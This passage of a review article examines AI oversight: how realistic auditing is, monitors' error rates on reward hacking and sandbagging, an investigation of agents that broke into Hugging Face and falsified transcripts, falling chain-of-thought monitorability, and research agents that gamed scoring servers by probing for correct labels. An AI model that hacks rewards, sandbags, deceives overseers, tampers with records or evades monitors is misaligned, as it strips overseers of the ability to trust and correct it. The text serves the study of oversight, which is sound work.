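With so few tasks, differences of one or two points are not meaningful. The larger changes suggest that the auditor's surroundings can matter as much as the choice of model, as the auditor's instructions did in Petri's first trial. When judges compared the two kinds of audit directly, they chose the DISH version as more realistic 59.2 per cent of the time on average. So one audit can look more realistic than another without being mistaken for real use more often.

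The same researchers obtained larger gains by having the target help the auditor. In their method, called critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next move, the target comments on how realistic it looks, and the auditor revises it. The target then chooses the more realistic version, and the audited conversation continues with it. The win rate roughly tripled for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with each target judging its own audits, and spoken awareness of the test fell by about half. A more capable target should notice more giveaways, so its ability to recognize tests can also help make them more realistic.

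Even so, every win rate remained below 50 per cent, and each further gain required multiplying the computing power. Scores for worrying behaviour rose slightly for the two Claude models and fell slightly for GPT-5.5. Longer audits, with the limit raised from 30 turns to 235, used similar computing power and brought out more worrying behaviour than critique refinement did, but the conversations were less realistic.

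Persistence seems to work better than realism for finding faults in present models. But it is little use against a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Critique refinement could also fail against such a model, because it relies on the target's honest advice. A deceptive target could approve unconvincing drafts and so keep its tests easy to recognise.

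## Do more capable monitors catch more misbehaviour?

A monitor reads what a model does in ordinary use, so it does not have to stage a situation that the target will believe is real, as an auditor does. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company now monitors all external work in which the model uses tools, which uses a significant amount of computing power. But nearly all the transcripts such a monitor reads are harmless, and it has to pick out the few that are not.

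### What a monitor reads and how researchers score it

A monitor may see only the target's actions (the commands it ran, the files it changed, the messages it sent), only its chain of thought, or the whole record. A monitor with a partial view can miss misbehaviour. When a model cheats on a programming task by hard-coding the expected answers, the evidence is in the code. But a deliberately wrong answer may look like an honest mistake unless the monitor can read the model's reasoning.

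A monitor usually gives each transcript a suspicion score, and people review every transcript that scores above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more harmless work. To compare monitors fairly, researchers set each one to flag the same share of harmless transcripts (the false-positive rate) and report the share of transcripts containing misbehaviour that it catches.

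Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare, as the lies were in the observer's test. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 1 per cent are bad. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of bad transcripts at a 5 per cent false-positive rate flags 8,000 of the 10,000 bad ones and 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones. Only about 14 per cent of its 57,500 alarms are real. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take one person nearly five years of full-time work, and the 2,000 bad transcripts the monitor missed would still go unread.

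The rarer the misbehaviour, the less an alarm means:

| Share of transcripts that are bad | Alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125,000 | 80,000 | 64% |
| 1% | 57,500 | 8,000 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 50,750 | 800 | 1.6% |

As models become better behaved, reviewers using an unchanged monitor spend more of their time on false alarms. A more capable monitor would help mainly by raising fewer of them. In the 1 per cent case, catching every bad transcript instead of 80 per cent would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 14 to 17 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5 per cent, while still catching 80 per cent of bad transcripts, would raise it to 62 per cent.

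A developer can also pass the alarms to a second, more expensive monitor. If it kept 90 per cent of the real alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones, people would have 9,675 transcripts to read, and about three-quarters of them would contain misbehaviour. But this assumes the second monitor makes different mistakes from the first, which a copy of the same model would not reliably do.

### The same test a year later

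To measure a monitor's error rates, researchers need transcripts they already know to be good or bad. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had been using monitors to protect its tests without knowing how reliable they were. To find out, it built a collection of 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research problems, which it describes in *MALT* (2025). People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, and only these counted towards the monitors' scores.

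The collection's examples of reward hacking arose naturally. METR searched old transcripts for unusual scores and telltale words, and people confirmed 103 cases in which a model had tried to get round a task's rules. In one case, a model that was supposed to speed up a training script submitted a link to the original model instead of training a new one.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, was harder to find. METR had no natural examples of the most serious kinds, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to fail or sabotage tasks without getting caught. The model's reasoning often mentioned these instructions, which would have made the sandbagging obvious to a monitor. A second model therefore edited the reasoning, for example changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

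At a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the best monitors caught 87 per cent of the reward hacking and 78 per cent of the sandbagging. METR chose that rate because its staff could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation. GPT-5 was the best monitor overall. The Claude models did rather poorly, perhaps because nobody had adapted the monitors' instructions to each model.

In one surprising monitoring failure, the target had replaced the clock that measured its program's speed, so the program appeared to run a thousand times faster. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the target had made valid improvements without interfering with any timers.

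*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's test a year later with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had tested, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking, a real improvement on METR's best result. They caught about 80 per cent of the sandbagging, which was almost no improvement.

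The improvement may be smaller than it looks. METR's figure of 87 per cent is based on only 103 examples of reward hacking, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 79 and 92 per cent. METR published only part of its collection, so the two studies may not have used the same transcripts. Newer models could also have seen the published transcripts during training.

There are two plausible reasons why detection of sandbagging hardly improved. First, the transcripts may lack the necessary evidence. When METR hid the targets' reasoning, monitors caught reward hacking about as well as before but did worse on sandbagging. A model that pretends to fail can take the same actions as a model that can't do the task, and then no monitor can tell them apart from their actions alone. Second, the labels are debatable. The collection counts some behaviour that may be innocent as sandbagging, such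 as a model giving up early, and a monitor that doesn't flag it may be right.

Real sandbagging could be much harder to catch than these staged cases, in which the target often writes down its intention. METR advises against relying on this kind of monitoring to detect sandbagging. The natural examples may also overstate the monitors' performance, because the collection contains only cheating that people or models had already found.

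Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to classify the transcripts. Different instructions would probably have worked, but Hall and Thompson kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable. Their figures therefore exclude two of the stronger models a developer might have wanted to use.

They conclude that monitors are not yet good enough where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The arithmetic bears this out. If *p* is the share of bad transcripts and *F* the share that the monitor flags, then for the monitor described above

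*F* = 0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*F* − 0.05)/0.75.

If a monitor flags 5.75 per cent of transcripts, a developer can therefore estimate that 1 per cent are bad, even though most of the alarms are false. But the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the error rates. If the true false-positive rate on new transcripts were 5.5 per cent, the same formula would give 1.7 per cent. The developer would have to measure the error rates again on transcripts like its own, which means having people read some of them.

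### Telling a monitor what to look for

Some misbehaviour goes unnoticed even when it is in plain sight. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested nine models on a privacy fault in a service that handles many customers' data. A customer asks for a piece of personal information, the assistant states a value that may belong to another customer, and the monitor decides whether to release the reply.

In the easiest version, every leaked value is the wrong kind of answer to the customer's question. For example, a customer asks for a delivery address and the assistant replies "O+", a blood group. A 20-line program that compares the reply with the possible values for an address catches every such leak. Monitors are scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean replies approved, so a monitor that always gives the same verdict scores 50 per cent. The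 nine models averaged 60.9 per cent, and the best reached 70.

In the hardest version, the leaked value is a perfectly plausible address that happens to be someone else's. The reply then contains no evidence of the leak. Xu states the limit that applies to any monitor reading a single reply:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much leaked and clean replies differ as groups. It is 0 if the two groups are exactly alike and 1 if no reply could belong to both. When TV is 0, no reader can do better than guess, and the models scored about 50 per cent. They scored 60.9 per cent when TV was 1, where a perfect score is possible, so they failed to use evidence they had.

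Xu did not detect better performance from more capable models. The rank correlation between capability and performance was 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two orderings match exactly. With only nine models, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.75, so capability might help a great deal or even hurt. Xu acknowledges that the test could have detected only large effects.

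The models were also old, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The experiment limited each verdict to 40 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. A current model that reasons before it answers might notice that a blood group is not an address.

Adding one instruction, to check whether the stated value was of the right kind, raised the average of seven models from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent. Xu takes this as evidence that the shortfall is mostly not due to a lack of capability. The models could make the comparison once someone had suggested it. But working out what to check is also an ability, and a monitor needs it most when nobody has anticipated the fault. A developer who knows the fault can make up for much of a monitor's weakness with a good instruction or a 20-line program.

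Some leaks can't be detected from a single reply, so the monitor needs something to compare the reply with. Xu supplied either the customer's true record or a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed. Xu also gave some monitors an explicit rule to block the reply if the two values differed.

| What the monitor had | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule |
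|---|---|---|
| One reply | 50.5% | 50.4% (the monitor imagined a second run) |
| One reply and a real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One reply and the true record (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining a second run did not help the models because they usually repeated the value they had already seen. None of the six models made mistakes when they had the true record and the rule.

The remedy did not transfer reliably to sycophancy. Xu showed the monitor how the assistant answered the same question when the user took the opposite view. Models scored 83.9 per cent on average, but individual scores ranged from 50 to 100. GPT-4o mini, which had scored in the high nineties on privacy, did no better than chance on sycophancy. Comparing a model's performance on related tasks or under different instructions might similarly help detect sandbagging, but Xu did not test that.

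Deciding how much of the reply to compare is also hard. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7 per cent of leaks in that value but 1.4 per cent of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that checked for any difference caught 90.4 per cent of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7 per cent of clean replies, because a model rarely words an answer the same way twice.

The first version of Xu's test had a flaw that two frontier models missed when they checked it and approved all 40 kinds of personal data. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat guessing by blocking large numbers. The two models' agreement was therefore very weak evidence that the test was sound. Fixing the flaw overturned three of Xu's findings.

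### Investigating the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to learn what the agents had done and why.

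There were about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. If the transcripts averaged a million words, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 40 years to read them all once.

The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large hierarchies of other agents. The agents sorted the messages into categories, searched the transcripts for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect. They used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. OpenAI also raised the usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. According to METR, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

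The analysis agents made mistakes that people were slow to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of their own actions found 96 but missed several that the investigators found in other ways.

Estimates also depended on how the investigators framed the question. By one count, at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier counts, which used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering, gave about 50 per cent. Estimating how common a behaviour is therefore requires a precise definition as well as known error rates.

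The investigators tried to check the agents' work, but it ran to well over a thousand pages of analysis, and short transcript excerpts made little sense without context. The best checks used independent records. For example, the team devised a way to reconstruct when each action had happened and tested it against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. No such record existed for most questions about the agents' reasoning.

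GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to private code under an innocent description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have *overstated* the concern, partly because other agents had approved the action. The investigators found no sign that either analysis agent was lying, but they worry that summaries like these made the agents' conduct look more innocent than it was.

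A bias towards accepting the excuses that agents write for themselves is harder to correct than random error. An analyst that misses one deceptive act in five at random still reports a fair sample of them, but an analyst with this bias will miss the most skilfully excused acts, even if it reads more transcripts.

The investigators also had no protection against analysis agents that deliberately misled them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. This arrangement is a concern because models tend to favour their own writing, and because transcripts full of agents helping one another might encourage the analyst to do the same. METR noticed no specific lies but was not confident that it would have detected them.

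A model from another developer could have reread a sample of the transcripts, which would at least have exposed errors specific to GPT-5.6 Sol. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models faithfully audit other models from the same company.

### Are newer models better investigators?

Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the Hugging Face inquiry a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on unreliable agents. *How good are slop vestigators* introduced a test of how well models investigate incidents. The model receives the logs of a different incident, in which OpenAI agents used an obscure German wiki as a message board, and has to write a report of up to 3,000 words on what happened and why. Human researchers had already investigated this incident, and the testers extracted 38 usable findings from their report. Coverage of these findings counts for 70 per cent of a model's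 score, and the quality of its summary counts for the rest.

The most recent models did not always do best. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score of the twelve models tested, at 51.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 48.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 45.9. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as the most capable model it has broadly deployed, scored 38.4.

Part of Astra's trouble was choosing what to report. When the testers allowed 5,000 words, its coverage of the findings rose by 6 percentage points, the largest rise in that comparison. More time usually helped too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29 per cent with ten minutes and 48.6 per cent with two hours, a larger gap than the one between Sol and any other leading model.

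OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents on the wiki came from an AI company. This could have been bias towards OpenAI, so the testers altered the logs to make the agents look like Anthropic's. OpenAI's models still tended not to name a company, and the testers found no significant bias in favour of a model's own developer. However, the altered logs kept the agents' writing style, so a model might still have recognised agents from its own developer.

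All these scores measure agreement with one human report, and another model did most of the grading. A model would get no credit for finding something important that the human researchers had missed. The test also provides a fixed set of logs, whereas the investigators at OpenAI had to notice that their first sets were incomplete and ask for more.

Refusals were a problem here too. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every request, and several Opus 5 runs switched to the older Opus 4.8 partway through. OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks had also hindered METR's investigators, who could work properly only after OpenAI switched the safeguards off for them. Transcripts of serious misbehaviour tend to contain the material these safeguards are meant to block. As developers add stricter safeguards to their most capable models, outside overseers may need special access to use those models at all.

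### Do the targets stay readable?

A better monitor can use only the evidence that a target leaves behind. Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can predict facts about a model's behaviour from what the model writes. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI released a set of tests for it, which other researchers have since adopted. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) explains the three types:

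- **Intervention.** Researchers change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and establish that this affects its answers. The monitor has to recognise the influence in the model's reasoning.
- **Process.** Researchers set a problem whose solution requires certain steps, such as applying a particular theorem. The monitor has to identify the steps from the reasoning.
- **Outcome.** The monitor has to predict some property of the final response from the reasoning alone.

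The intervention tests need careful scoring because a hint does not determine every answer. If a hint raises a model's success rate from 40 to 70 per cent, at least 30 of every 70 successes, or 43 per cent, must be due to it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses this minimum as a benchmark. A monitor that attributes a smaller share of the successes to the hint has missed some of the hint's influence.

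For the outcome tests, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a measure called g-mean², which here is the share of bad cases caught multiplied by the share of harmless cases passed. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of bad cases and passes 95 per cent of harmless ones scores 0.76, and one that flags everything scores 0.

According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. They also found that a weak monitor watching a stronger model did better when it had more computing power to think with, and that this extra thinking helped more when the monitor could read the stronger model's reasoning. These findings were encouraging for scalable oversight because they suggested that a weak monitor could oversee a stronger model that reasoned at length.

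A monitorability score depends on the monitor and on how much the target writes. A model could look more transparent only because it is wordier, or because a better monitor read its reasoning. The Beam report therefore uses the same monitor for both models and compares them at similar output lengths.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* argues that this weakness is reassuring for safety, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily alter it to hide misbehaviour from a monitor.

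GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is better at controlling its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less monitorable and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In a more detailed account quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths, so shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

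Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from such tests, and that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than Sol overall. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as reporting that monitorability also decreased in the company's standard tests.

A more capable monitor may not be able to compensate when the target leaves the incriminating part out of its reasoning. METR examined a related problem by having a model rewrite the reasoning in its transcripts to be shorter, vaguer, full of irrelevant remarks or in a mixture of languages. Monitors did about as well as before. The rewrites were meant to keep the substance of the reasoning while making it harder to follow, and a strong monitor can cope with that. If the incriminating part is never written down, the monitor has to infer it from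 the target's actions, and METR's results suggest that this works better for reward hacking than for sandbagging.

Lower monitorability also makes a fall in flags harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, which OpenAI presents as evidence of better alignment. But if a monitor caught 80 per cent of one model's misbehaviour and 40 per cent of the next one's, the number of correct flags would halve with no change in behaviour. Astra also did better in OpenAI's other alignment tests, and much misbehaviour is visible in a model's actions, so some of the improvement is probably real, though we can't tell how much from the number of flags.

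Greater control over its reasoning does not necessarily make a model harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared control and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship varied with the type of control and the type of test. For example, a model may be good at adding a required phrase to its reasoning but not at leaving out important information.

The design of the network could matter more in the long run. Press reports claimed that Astra is a looped Transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before it produces any text. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further and eventually producing models whose reasoning people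 can't read at all.

Existing tests might not give much warning of such a change. DiffusionGemma drafts and refines whole blocks of text instead of writing one token after another. It scored about as well on monitorability as the ordinary Gemma model, despite writing shorter chains of thought, but the researchers who tested it suspect that it sometimes reasons in ways its text doesn't reveal. OpenAI concludes from Astra's results that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Candidates include tools that read activations and an observer that shares the assistant's weights.

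## Can AI agents do the research that improves oversight?

People devised activation oracles, introspection adapters and most of the situations that auditing agents stage, often with help from models. If agents could do this research themselves, progress in oversight would depend much less on a few hundred specialists. In experiments published in 2026, agents did some of it well, but mostly on problems where a computer could score each new idea within an hour or two.

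### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

People may one day have to train models whose work they can't fully judge. Researchers imitate this situation by having a small, weak model, which stands in for people, teach a larger, stronger one, which stands in for a future system. The small model labels a set of examples, getting some wrong, and the larger model trains on those labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., OpenAI, 2023) introduced this approach, called weak-to-strong supervision.

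A student that merely imitated its teacher would end up no better than the teacher. But a strong model may already know most of what the task requires, and then even faulty labels can show it which task to perform. The usual measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (result − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that scores 65 per cent after training on the teacher's labels has recovered 5 of the 20 points, or 0.25 of the gap. To recover 0.97 of the gap, it would need to score 79.4 per cent.

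Researchers can calculate this figure only because they have the correct labels, which they hide from the student. When people supervise a system that knows more than they do, nobody has those labels. A small model's mistakes may also be easier for a student to overcome than human mistakes. For example, if people consistently prefer confident answers, a student could learn that preference as if it were part of the task.

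### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given this problem to AI agents at Anthropic. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the gap.

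The team then ran nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Each could write code, train models and send its student's predictions to a server, which returned a score. The agents shared their findings and code with each other. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

For example, another of their methods, which recovered 0.78, first prompts the untrained student to choose the better of two replies, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. If the student's answers are consistent but differ from the teacher's label, the label is more likely to be wrong. The method estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example and corrects the labels accordingly. It then trains the student and uses the trained student's judgements to correct the labels again.

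Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to devise them. This supports the premise that checking work is easier than producing it, though here much of the checking had already been done by scoring the methods.

The comparison with people is less impressive than the two figures suggest. At eight hours a day, two researchers would have worked about 112 hours in a week, while the agents worked 800. The researchers were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The experiment does show that agents can make many competent attempts on a modest budget, more than most human teams have time for.

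The agents' results also depended on how the team organised them. In the main run, each agent began with a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much of the gap as the people had. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow. When they could choose their own steps, they tended to try an idea in a small test before running a full experiment.

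### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On a set of mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. On programming questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also grouped the programs by which model had written them, since some models were right more often than others.

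Another trick was to extract correct labels from the scoring server. Each question had two possible answers, so an agent could change its answer to one question, leave the others alone and submit again. If the score rose, the new answer was right. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed as few as about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating. The team also used only the chat task for the main search, because it was the hardest to game.

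Letting agents score their work an unlimited number of times can produce misleading results even when no agent breaks a rule. Training involves random choices, so the same method gives slightly different results each time. An agent that trains many copies and keeps the highest-scoring one will report a better score without having found a better method.

### Moving the methods to other tasks

To test whether the agents' methods depended on luck or on a quirk of one dataset, Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and programming. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about double the human result there. The second recovered 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on programming. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

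The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and data about which replies people found helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which could easily have been chance. The method needs the model to have clear preferences of its own before training, and on these data its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of asking for these preferences, and they suspect they could have drawn out stronger ones.

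Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method was tried on a production model. The company's summary says it was the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was the label-correcting method that recovered 0.78. They say nobody had yet tried the best method on a production model. The trial therefore gives no evidence of a gain at that scale, but it doesn't show that the best method would fail there.

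Anthropic chose this problem partly because a solution might help with research that has no score. If a weak supervisor could reliably train a stronger model, people could use the same methods to teach agents to judge "fuzzy" work, such as whether a research project is worth doing. But nobody could calculate the gap recovered on such work, so developers would have to trust that methods that work on questions with known answers also work on questions without them. The agents' second method did not carry over even from chat to programming.

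### Repairing a fault from one example

Other projects use agents to repair faults in a model's behaviour. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts with one example of bad behaviour, such as a model giving up a correct answer because a user objects. The agent guesses what kinds of request produce the fault and writes many harmful requests of each kind, along with harmless ones that resemble them. It then trains the model repeatedly, adjusting the mix of examples each time, so that the model stops misbehaving without becoming overcautious or losing other skills.

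A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters ended up sycophantic only 5.3 per cent of the time on test cases that the agent had written and set aside. Its failure rate on a sycophancy benchmark written by other researchers fell from 68 to 42 per cent. The two tests measure somewhat different things, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a developer who saw only the agent's own test would have thought the sycophancy was almost gone.

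The agent had less success with a Llama model, which easily lost its general skills during training. To prevent this, the agent used 85 per cent of the training data to preserve those skills, and sycophancy fell by only a little over 2 percentage points. The hand-tuned settings that had suited the Qwen model were much worse for the Llama model, cutting its score on a general exam from 46 to 12 per cent.

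### A research loop for ten kinds of misbehaviour

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues applied the approach of the April experiment to ten kinds of misbehaviour. Each had existing benchmarks, and the team chose a small open model that did badly on them. Before the main search, four agents surveyed the research literature. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel, repeating these steps:

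1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method, which nobody may alter once the results are in.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, which checks that it follows the rules and matches the paper.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and share the result.

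The rules forbade agents from using benchmark questions as training data or having the target imitate a more capable model, so the agents couldn't simply pass on Claude's own good behaviour. A search lasted up to 48 hours and typically produced at least 150 methods.

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap between the target's original score and a perfect score that the target had closed. This resembles the gap recovered in weak-to-strong supervision, but with a perfect score as the ceiling. They combined the shares from the three to five benchmarks for each fault using the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* shares. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give the cube root of 0.192, or about 0.58.

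The geometric mean penalizes uneven improvement. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent can't make up for a lack of improvement on one benchmark by doing well on the others.

The best methods closed these shares of the gap, according to the version of the study that Chen and colleagues first released:

| Fault | What the target model did wrong | Gap closed |
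|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | Stated what it knew to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeyed instructions hidden in material it was processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helped with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Let a person's demographic group shape what it wrote | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information improperly | 57% |
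| Power seeking | Did harm or acted covertly to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims its source did not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it did not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents mostly refined known techniques. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already in the literature. For power seeking, 95 per cent trained it to prefer better answers to worse ones. When Chen and colleagues required the agents to try new ideas, their methods did at least as well on the scored benchmarks. The new method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy in Petri, the auditing tool in which one model stages situations for another.

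Established techniques are still useful if they work. But most of this research was a search for the right version of a known technique, and people had already supplied both the technique and the test.

### Did the repairs last outside the tests?

For each fault, one benchmark was hidden from the agents, and the operating system blocked their access to it. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method from the search also improved the target on the hidden benchmark. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over in this way.

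Some hidden tests were harder than others. The hidden test for prompt injection had the model operate software tools, which none of the scored benchmarks did. The hidden tests for power seeking and privacy were each a separate part of a benchmark the agents were already optimising for, so success on them is weaker evidence of a general change.

The team then used the hidden tests to choose one of the leading methods for each fault, and tested it in two further ways. In Petri audits of one, three and five turns, the repaired models behaved better than the originals in almost every comparison. These audits provide the more independent evidence, because nobody had used Petri scores to select a method, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 both staged and judged them. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the largest of these had only 14 billion parameters.

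The repairs also seem to have weakened some of the target's other abilities. The scoring program rejected methods that damaged the target's general abilities, but used only a few hundred questions on each of three tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points would usually pass. For all ten faults, the chosen method made the target worse at following exact instructions, and for five of them its score fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points.

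Any one of these falls could be chance, but if the repairs had no real effect and the ten results were independent, the chance of all ten falling would be only about one in a thousand. Some loss of ability is therefore likely. Customers may not want a model that flatters less if it also ignores the format they ask for.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) announced the study on 28 August, and the paper first appeared under the same title. A revised version of the paper is more cautious. It replaces "reliably" with a claim limited to "well-characterized" failures and describes general ability as "largely" preserved. It also describes the benchmarks as specified in advance rather than objective; a benchmark can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. These changes bring the paper's claims closer to its results.

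### Agents against human researchers

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with people by collecting 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop them. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The team implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to reach that point.

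But the human researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any scores. If an agent's method improved two benchmarks but slightly worsened a third, the agent would see the result for each benchmark as well as the total score of zero, and could fix the problem on its next attempt. A researcher with the same idea would be left with the zero. The revised paper acknowledges this difference by calling the human ideas "one-shot". On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero.

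The agents also had an advantage because their result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would exceed the methods' true quality by about 13 points on average. Chen and colleagues point out this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The hidden tests show that the agents' methods brought real improvement, but not how researchers would have done with 150 attempts.

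Averages make the difference look even larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent. The agents' figure averages the best results of several searches, while the researchers' figure averages all six human ideas, including the poor ones. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Since that method closed 82 per cent of the gap, the best human proposal must have closed about 68 per cent, which is a good result for a single attempt.

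The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Even if people could match the agents by testing and revising their ideas, few organisations would pay them to try 150 versions. Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose or build the tests, agents should search for promising methods, and people should refine what the agents find.

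The team also tested whether agents do better when they start from a human idea. Agents were given one in 30 searches and chose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may no longer need an experienced researcher's guidance on problems like these, but agents in both groups had read a survey of human research. The result suggests that one more human idea helps little once agents have read about existing research, but it doesn't show that they could have done as well without that research.

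### Repairing a slightly stronger model

In most of this work, a very capable model repaired much weaker ones. Overseers will eventually need to repair models more capable than themselves, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent worked on all ten faults at once. It could create training examples but not change the training method, and the team rejected any attempt that significantly worsened any fault, made the model refuse harmless requests more often, or made it more aware of being tested.

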